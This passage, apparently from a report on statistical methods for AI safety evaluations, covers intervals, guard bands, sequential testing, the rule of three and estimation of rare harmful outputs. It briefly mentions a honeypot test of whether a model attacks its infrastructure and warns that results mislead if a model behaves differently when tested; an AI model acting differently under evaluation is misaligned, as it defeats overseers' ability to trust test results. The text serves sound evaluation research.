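More trials shrink the range of true rates for which the verdict is unreliable. When the true rate is near a threshold of 50 per cent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. Testers need four times as many trials to halve the standard error. These figures apply to repeated trials on one item, or to a single trial on each of many randomly chosen items. For repeated trials on each of several items, testers need the variance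 formula from the previous section.

### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 passes in 10, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more passes would happen only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 65 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 passes in 10, the interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent. Both intervals include 50 per cent, so neither result shows whether the model's true rate is above or below a 50 per cent threshold. For 30 passes in 100, the interval runs only from 21 to 40 per cent, entirely below that threshold.

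Many researchers use a simpler formula, which assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

Under the normal approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's pass rate is 2 to 58 per cent after 3 passes in 10. After 1 pass in 10 it is −9 to 29 per cent, although a rate can't be negative. After 10 passes in 10 it is 100 to 100 per cent, which would mean the model never fails, but ten passes can't prove that.

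The formula fails on small tests partly because it assumes a symmetric bell curve, while results are skewed when the true rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. It also uses the observed rate to estimate the spread, so an extreme result makes the interval too narrow just when the estimate is furthest from the true rate. A model with a true rate of 90 per cent passes all ten trials 35 per cent of the time, and each time the "95 per cent" interval misses the true rate.

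In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 questions, using true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the usual formula. The Wilson interval uses the spread expected at each candidate rate instead of the spread at the observed rate. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For 3 passes in 10, the Wilson interval is 11 to 60 per cent and the Bayesian interval is 11 to 61 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula is adequate for large tests that meet its assumptions, but argue that the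 alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on those tests. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every test size.

Later simulations support much of this advice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate on tests with 15 to 100 items. Both papers warn against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, because its intervals are usually too narrow on small tests. They differ on how to compare two models on the same items. In Arawjo's simulations, the older Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case accuracy than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster.

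The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide, but their simulations average over many rates. With ten trials and a true rate of 1.7 per cent, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84 per cent of the time, because a single pass pushes its lower end above 1.7 per cent. The exact interval's extra width may be worth accepting when the threshold is a very low rate.

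### Guard bands

An interval describes the uncertainty, but testers also need a rule for acting on it. Industrial inspectors often use a guard band, a margin between the specified limit and the limit at which they act. If a part must be no longer than 100 millimetres and the measurement could be wrong by up to 0.1, a cautious inspector accepts only parts that measure 99.9 or less.

The same idea works for uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. Jiang and Yang propose approving a process only if its measured index is at least

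C₀ + κ/√n, with κ = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

where C₀ is the official threshold, n is the number of measurements and σ/√n is the standard error of the index. α is the chance of approval that the manufacturer will tolerate for a process exactly on the line, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard errors. For α = 5 per cent, that number is 1.645. With 32 measurements and a σ of about 1, the margin is 1.645/√32, or 0.29, so the process has to score 1.62 instead of 1.33.

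To see how often this matters, Jiang and Yang took 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times, and resampled the measurements 5,000 times per dimension. Most verdicts hardly ever changed, but for 7.8 per cent of the dimensions the verdict flipped in more than a fifth of the resamples. Eleven per cent of the dimensions had a measured index within 0.29 of the threshold. The share of AI models this close to a safety threshold could be quite different, since it depends on where developers set their thresholds and when they test.

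Unlike in a factory, a high score in a test of dangerous capabilities is bad, so a cautious tester puts the margin below the threshold. For a threshold rate L, σ is √(L(1 − L)), and the tester clears the model only if its observed rate over n trials is at most L − κ/√n. With a threshold of 50 per cent and an α of 5 per cent, the margin κ/√n is 26 percentage points for 10 trials, 8.2 for 100 and 2.6 for 1,000.

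The table shows the chance of a flag in a 100-trial test under three rules. The first puts the margin below the line, the second has no margin, and the third puts the margin above the line.

| True rate | Flag at 42 or more | Flag at 50 or more | Flag at 59 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 76% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 96% | 54% | 4% |
| 55% | over 99% | 87% | 24% |
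| 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | 62% |

The cautious rule almost eliminates false clearances, but it raises the chance of a false alarm for a 40 per cent model from 3 to 38 per cent. The verdict is still a coin flip for some models, now those with a true rate of about 41.5 per cent, but clearing them would not be a mistake.

Small tests wrongly flag models below the threshold much more often. With ten trials, the margin of 26 points means that testers can clear a model only if it passes at most twice. They would then flag a 40 per cent model 83 per cent of the time and a 20 per cent model 32 per cent of the time. With 1,000 trials, they would almost never flag the 40 per cent model. A developer who wants both wrong flags and wrong clearances to be rare therefore has to run more trials.

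### Setting the margin by the cost of each error

How large the margin should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Let π be the probability, given the test results, that the true rate is above the line. Clearing the model has an expected cost of π times the cost of a false clearance. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − π times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is the cheaper choice when

π < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false clearance)

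Jiang and Yang (2026) give this rule for factories in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* and describe guard bands as approximations to it. The table applies the rule to a test of 100 trials with a threshold of 50 per cent, where one standard error is five percentage points.

| Cost of a false clearance compared with a false alarm | Clear if π is below | Highest observed rate at which to clear |
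|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% | 54.2% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 45.8% |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 41.8% |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 38.4% |

If a false alarm is worse than a false clearance, the margin moves above the line. This could be reasonable for an early screening test if a flag would stop useful work and a better test will follow anyway. For a test that decides whether a model with catastrophic abilities goes on sale, a false clearance is likely to be far worse. The margin grows slowly as one mistake becomes worse relative to the other, so people can disagree considerably about how much worse it is and still choose similar margins. Treating a false clearance as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times, lowers the limit by only 3.4 points.

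The table assumes that, before the test, all true rates near the threshold were equally plausible. If similar models had all scored below 10 per cent, there would be more reason to doubt that a model scoring 45 per cent has a true rate that high. The rule also treats every false clearance as equally bad, although a model just above the threshold is usually only slightly more dangerous than one just below it.

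### Combining several tests

Developers usually run many tests, so they need a rule for combining the verdicts. If any one alarm is enough to flag a model, false alarms accumulate. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a model below the line on all of them sets off at least one alarm

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

of the time. If every test has to trip, false alarms practically disappear, but so do many real crossings. Suppose a model is above the line on all 20 tests and each detects this 90 per cent of the time. All 20 will trip together only 12 per cent of the time.

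Testers can compromise by requiring a minimum number of alarms before they flag a model. With a minimum of four out of 20, the false-alarm rate is 1.6 per cent, and testers will almost always flag the model that is above the threshold on every test. But the rule works badly if the tests measure different abilities. A model that is dangerous only in chemistry might trip the chemistry test every time and the other 19 only by chance. It would then reach four alarms only 7 per cent of the time.

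Testers can also keep the "any alarm" rule and require stronger evidence for each alarm. To bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent, they must lower the rate for each of the 20 tests to about 0.26 per cent. A test that used to detect a given crossing 90 per cent of the time would then detect it only about 55 per cent of the time, unless they ran more trials.

These calculations assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the tests share items, their errors tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than 64 per cent. Arawjo notes that the standard corrections are then stricter than necessary. For comparing models on the same set of at least 30 items, he recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap.

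### A model of how tests detect dangerous capabilities

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a set of tests. The model places every AI system and every test on a single scale of danger. In the model, testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which a test detected anything.

A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. Over a very short stretch of the scale, of length du, the chance that a test detects the capability is r(u)du. A system that has crossed the threshold y* and reached level y_t goes unnoticed only if the tests miss it on every stretch between the two. Multiplying the chances of all these misses together gives

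P(crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If r is 0.5 throughout, testers will detect the crossing 39 per cent of the time when the system is one unit above the threshold, and 92 per cent of the time when it is five units above. If r is 2, they will detect it 86 per cent and almost 100 per cent of the time. The chance of detection therefore rises gradually in this model too, even though the threshold is sharp.

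Bova and colleagues then let danger rise by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Excluding missed crossings, the more sensitive tests detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the less sensitive ones after 1.5. The less sensitive tests missed the crossing just under 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers lowered the sensitivity to 0.1 for all levels above 6, as if there were no money to build harder tests, the miss rate rose to about 40 per cent for the less sensitive tests and was about 10 per cent for the more sensitive ones.

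The result depends on the tests above the threshold, because a system that has crossed it may already pass every test below it. But testers who concentrate only on the threshold would get little warning that systems were approaching it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the testing budget between tests near the current level of danger and harder tests.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats danger as one-dimensional, so it can't represent a system that is dangerous in chemistry and harmless in hacking. It assumes there are no false alarms, meaning that tests above a system's true level always come out negative. If false alarms were possible, taking the highest detection would have the same problem as the "any alarm" rule above, and adding tests could make the estimate too high. The model also assumes that misses at different levels are independent, but a single fault,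 such as poor prompting, could spoil all the tests at once.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that r(y) is hard to work out for real tests. They chose the sensitivities for illustration, so the 40 per cent figure does not measure how often today's tests miss a crossing.

### Retesting until the result is favourable

A developer who dislikes a verdict can run the test again. Sometimes the developer has a good reason to do so, such as a broken server. But if the developer repeats the test only after a flag and stops as soon as the model is cleared, the error rate rises quickly. Under the original rule of five passes in ten, a model with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of being cleared in one test and a 60 per cent chance of being cleared at least once in five tests.

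Testers can also bias the result in the other direction by repeating a test until it raises an alarm. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of raising the alarm on each test, they will flag it about 90 per cent of the time within five tests.

The remedy is to pool the trials from every test. Five tests of ten trials make 50 trials, and if the testers flag the model at 25 or more passes, they will wrongly clear a model with a true pass rate of 60 per cent only 6 per cent of the time. They also have to fix the number of tests beforehand or choose a rule that accounts for stopping early. An outsider who sees only the final test can't make this correction, so a developer should report every run, including the abandoned ones.

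### Stopping early without inflating the error

Testers often want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear, especially when each trial is expensive. But if they do, a random run of passes or failures may mislead them. A tester who checks at the 5 per cent level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

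Sequential tests solve this with a rule that holds however often the testers look. One version works like a bet. Suppose testers want to show that a model is below the 50 per cent line. They start with an imaginary £1 and bet against the claim that its true rate is 50 per cent or more:

1. After each failure, they multiply their money by 1.4.
2. After each pass, they multiply it by 0.6.
3. If the money ever reaches £20, they stop and clear the model.

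If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the testers lose money on average. Somebody who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because a greater chance would make the game profitable on average. The risk of a false clearance is therefore at most 5 per cent, no matter when the testers stop.

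Each multiplier is the probability of the outcome at a true rate of 30 per cent divided by its probability at 50 per cent, which gives 0.7/0.5 for a failure and 0.3/0.5 for a pass. Abraham Wald used this kind of ratio in his sequential test of 1945. Statisticians now call the running total an e-process, and the general rule is to stop testing when it reaches 1/α. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule for language-model tests that select the most informative items.

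Nine failures in a row are enough to clear a model. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent takes about 40 trials to clear on average, while a test of fixed size would need about 60 to clear it 95 per cent of the time with the same risk of error. An unlucky sequence can take many more than 60. Testers can also run a second bet with the multipliers swapped, and flag the model if that bet reaches £20. If the true rate is 45 per cent, both bets tend to lose money, so there may never be a verdict. Testers therefore need to decide in advance what to do if they run out of trials, and a cautious developer would treat the model as flagged.

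Bayesian methods offer another way to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. It argues that a Bayesian conclusion is valid under any stopping rule because it depends only on the data and the starting assumptions. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistics, reports that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions. The two positions partly concern different guarantees. A Bayesian conclusion can be correct given its assumptions without limiting how often testers would clear a model that is exactly at the threshold. Testers who have promised a maximum rate of false clearance need that limit. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that its method may fail if testers choose items in response to earlier results or if the model changes during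 the test.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let testers choose items as they go. An auditor looks for any sizeable group of inputs on which a system performs below a required level, and in each round bets against a group they choose. In the experiments, auditors sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Because auditors deliberately look for weak points, testers can't use the results to estimate average performance. Finding a weak group shows that the system falls short, but failing to find one shows that it meets the standard everywhere only if the auditor's method would eventually have found any weak group that existed.

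## What a test with no failures shows about rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million trials will be absent from a test of 1,000 trials 99.9 per cent of the time. If people then use the model a billion times, the behaviour should occur about 1,000 times. That much use is realistic, because people send language models billions of requests a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). A behaviour that never occurred in a developer's test could therefore appear soon after release.

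### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises. The upper 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which it has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

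p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. AdvBench, one of Larsen's two sources of harmful requests, has 520 items. If a model refuses all of them, the rule puts the upper limit at 3/520, or about 0.6 per cent. The exact figure is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

| Clean trials | Upper 95 per cent limit |
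|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

These limits are one-sided. The two-sided exact intervals in the previous section allow only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, so for 520 trials with no failures their upper limit is a little higher, at 0.71 per cent.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 trials would both usually complete 520 trials without a failure. The limit also depends on the number of trials. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. If there were 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent, but if there were 1,000, it is probably below 0.3 per cent.

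### How much a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three shows which failure rates are still plausible after a clean result. In a single-author preprint, Kaur asks how far such a result should move someone from thinking a model is unsafe towards thinking it is acceptable. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary. The paper adds a way to work out, before a test, what a clean result could show.

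Suppose an unsafe model fails at a rate p and an acceptable one at a lower rate rp. In most of Kaur's examples r is one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe model would produce it, divided by the chance that the acceptable model would:

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. The table shows the new odds after 520 trials without a failure, starting from even odds.

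| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Λ | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean result is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 per cent and almost worthless against a rate of 0.01 per cent. Testers can also turn the formula round to find how many clean trials they need. To bring Λ down to a target τ, they need

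n = ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)) ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Kaur gives these numbers for r = 0.5:

| Aim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A failure that is ten times rarer needs a test ten times as large. The target τ is the factor by which the test must multiply the odds of "unsafe", and like the size of a guard band, it depends on how harmful each error would be. If a false clearance is L times as bad as a false alarm, and the odds of "unsafe" before the test were O, then τ = 1/(L × O). With L at 100 and even odds, the testers must cut the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 trials at a 1 per cent failure rate. If they already thought the model nine times as likely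 to be acceptable as unsafe, about 480 trials would be enough.

Kaur's term for the most that one result can change the odds, given the largest test that anyone can afford, is the "evidential ceiling" of the test. For evidence of safety, a clean result at full size reaches this ceiling. With a maximum of N trials, a clean result can't meet the target if the unsafe rate is below roughly

−ln τ / (N(1 − r))

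With at most 100,000 trials and the weak target of halving the odds, the boundary is a failure rate of about 0.0014 per cent, or one in 72,000. If the target is to cut the odds a hundredfold, the boundary is about one in 11,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

This boundary would be ten times lower for a developer who could run a million trials. It also depends on the choice of r, because a test with no failures does little to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate. If the alternative is a model that never fails, halving the odds at a failure rate of 0.001 per cent takes about 69,000 trials without a failure, which is within the limit of 100,000, instead of 139,000.

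Existing public tests are far smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of trials would show no failures on that test 12 per cent of the time, and none on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. If it failed on 0.01 per cent of trials, those figures would be 81 and 95 per cent.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

One failure would seem to be stronger evidence than any number of successes. Kaur shows that this is true only for rare failures. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is

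(1/r) × ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^(n − 1)

The factor 1/r appears because the unsafe model is 1/r times as likely to fail on each trial. The rest comes from the n − 1 trials without a failure, which are still evidence for the acceptable model. The table compares the two results for 520 trials and r = 0.5.

| Unsafe rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for "acceptable" | 6.8 to 1 for "acceptable" |
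| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for "acceptable" | 1.2 to 1 for "unsafe" |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for "acceptable" | 1.5 to 1 for "unsafe" |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for "acceptable" | 1.95 to 1 for "unsafe" |

The two results carry equal weight at an unsafe rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

which is 0.13 per cent here. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence. At an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

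An unsafe model with a 1 per cent failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, and an acceptable one two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either model would normally produce, so it also points towards "acceptable", though less strongly than no failures would. The unsafe rate must be between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent for one failure to point towards "unsafe" and still be weaker evidence than no failures.

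When the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, rather than how often, one failure that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose a method wrongly reports such an output 5 per cent of the time when the model cannot produce one. A reproduced output is then up to 20 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually give a clean result too.

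Kaur extends the calculation to expert testers who adapt their attack to the model's replies. Suppose a team's full attempt would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed attempt is then 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, which is about as strong as the evidence from 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent. If the team would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failed attempts in a row would be only 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model. An attack that succeeds against most unsafe models is therefore a good test only if it also usually fails against acceptable ones.

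These percentages are illustrations. To measure the first one, testers need to check how often the team catches a model that they know is unsafe. The result will be too optimistic if the new model behaves differently when tested. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

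Kaur's formulas, like the rule of three, assume that the trials are independent. Families of prompts written from the same template break this assumption, as the groups of questions on DROP did. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to roughly 1.1 per cent. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a model that includes the families directly.

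Sampling several replies to each prompt can cause similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The report gives the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, which is the one that matters to a user who asks once. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful replies, so the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 per cent.

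The calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule. If testers adopt a stricter grader that counts borderline replies as failures, the failure rate goes up and a smaller test can measure it. But a result of no failures then describes the combined rate of borderline and seriously harmful replies, not the rate of seriously harmful replies alone.

### Running the same prompts many times

The simplest way to find rarer failures is to run each prompt more times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also borrows stress testing from electronics, where engineers expose a device to heat and vibration to make faults appear sooner. For a language model, the stress is a higher sampling temperature or a slightly altered prompt.

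Broadwater first ran one small model repeatedly at several temperatures, up to 1.0, to find how many trials would give stable failure rates. The main study then used about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. A shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and a deep test ran each one many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Broadwater reports that models with similar scores in the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates in the deep test.

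The rule of three still applies because the test still counts failures. If 90 prompts each had 100 clean runs, or 9,000 in total, the average failure rate on those prompts would probably be below about 0.03 per cent. For any single prompt, with only 100 runs, the limit would be 3 per cent. About 3 per cent of similar prompts outside the test could still fail often, since the test used only 90 different prompts.

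The estimate would be wrong if a server fault affected many runs together, or if someone applied a rate measured at a high temperature to a model running at a lower one. Broadwater's definition of failure also includes gibberish and replies that the grader couldn't classify, so the failure rate isn't simply the rate of harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests from the public set StrongREJECT, with no jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful reply in a single trial at temperature zero with the share that got at least one harmful reply across the 10,000 samples.

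| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably includes some errors by the grader, another language model. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63 per cent of completely safe requests would have at least one false flag after 10,000 replies. Grader errors less easily explain the differences between the models, because all the models had the same grader.

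Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million trials. They needed fewer trials when they concentrated on inputs where failures cluster. On one template for arithmetic problems, about 82 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from particular numbers in the question, such as 35 × 43. Sampling failure-prone inputs more often cut the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. This worked on mathematics problems in which a few numbers could be changed. Harmful requests have no comparable list of inputs, and failures outside the expected cluster would be easy to miss.

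### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they test. The method has four steps:

1. They estimate the per-attempt rate p for each prompt in a test set.
2. They turn each rate into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
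4. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the Gumbel distribution. The line implies that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. It should be about 2.7 among 10,000 prompts and about 1.8 among 100,000, which is a failure rate of one in 60. A test in which the worst prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts could therefore predict a serious weakness after release.

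Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

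In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular text or keyword. The researchers could calculate it from the token probabilities, without sampling thousands of replies. A model can give dangerous instructions in many other words, so the true rate of harmful replies could be higher than p.

When the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual prompt can change its slope. The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can't predict the effect of a new kind of jailbreak, or of attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

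Ordinary changes of wording can greatly affect how often a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts, but to one rewording of it 19 per cent of the time.

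Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. However, they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both parts. Predicting the worst rate for new subjects would be harder.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling estimates a model's rare failure rate by using a second model that fails often. Testers sample replies from the second model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies sampled, including harmless ones.

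Suppose the second model gives a harmful reply 20 per cent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 replies from each model, the testers would see about 100 failures from the second but have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any from the original.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an important starting point for this work. Wu and Hilton studied small models that always picked the most likely token. They estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular rare token. Some methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Others fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolated from it. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation,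 and both did better than ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues adapted importance sampling to whole replies:

1. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and find a pattern that makes harmful replies more likely when they add it to the model.
2. They bring the altered model closer to the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.
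3. They use some of the requests to choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
4. They sample replies to every request from the altered model, grade them and calculate the weighted average.

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with counts from 10,000 replies by the original model. Angell and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. With the same number of samples, it was also at least as accurate as counting at measuring how often two models flattered the user or made things up.

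These tests provide little evidence about the rarest failures. The comparison left out every request with no harmful replies in 10,000, because there was no measured rate to compare with. The method can return estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, but nobody can check a figure that small by counting replies.

The main danger is that the original model fails in a way that the altered model rarely does. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful reply once in a million attempts and another kind once in 100,000. The altered model gives the first kind 20 per cent of the time but the second still only once in 100,000. In 1,000 replies, testers would see about 200 of the first kind and, 99 times in 100, none of the second. They would then report a rate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The other time in 100, they would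 see one reply of the second kind and report a rate of about one in 1,000. The method is right on average, but a typical result is far too low and looks precise.

Testers also need access to the model's parameters to add the pattern, so an outside auditor usually can't use this version. The experiments covered single replies from small models without long reasoning, although Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method.

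### Reaching a rare event in steps

A one-in-a-million event is as likely as six independent one-in-ten events in a row, and splitting methods use this fact. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start with many samples of a model's internal activity and score how close each is to producing the rare token. They discard the samples that score below a cut-off, copy the rest, and change the copies slightly to get new samples above the cut-off. They repeat this until the samples produce the token, then estimate the token's probability by multiplying together the shares of samples that survived each round.

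Parulekar and Liu used the same kind of task as Wu and Hilton, with models of one, two and four layers and true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They explain that the input searches often return zero because they find no input that produces the token. The best earlier extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats parts of the model's activity as independent when they aren't.

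When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who worries more about clearing an unsafe model than about flagging a safe one might therefore prefer the earlier method, even though it is less accurate.

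Splitting multiplies the estimated shares together, so their errors compound. If each of six shares were 20 per cent too low, the final estimate would be 74 per cent too low. Parulekar and Liu's version also draws samples from a fitted description of the model's activity. If that description assigns too low a probability to activity that real inputs produce, the estimate will be wrong however many samples the testers draw.

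Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with the text instead of the model's internal activity. Their method, which comes from physics, edits a reply again and again:

1. It cuts the reply at some point and lets the model write a new ending.
2. It scores the new reply for the property of interest.
3. It accepts the new ending more readily if the score has moved in the rare direction. In one example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, an edit that lowered the score from 2.26 to 0.91 still had an 87 per cent chance of acceptance.
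4. It repeats the process with stronger and stronger preferences for rare scores.
5. It combines the results and corrects for the preferences, which gives the original model's probabilities.

The team tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would write something very hard to read. Ordinary sampling of about 4 million stories found few or no examples at the extremes. With the new method, the team used a similar number of generated tokens to estimate probabilities many orders of magnitude lower. According to the slides, the method improves on ordinary sampling by a factor of 100 million.

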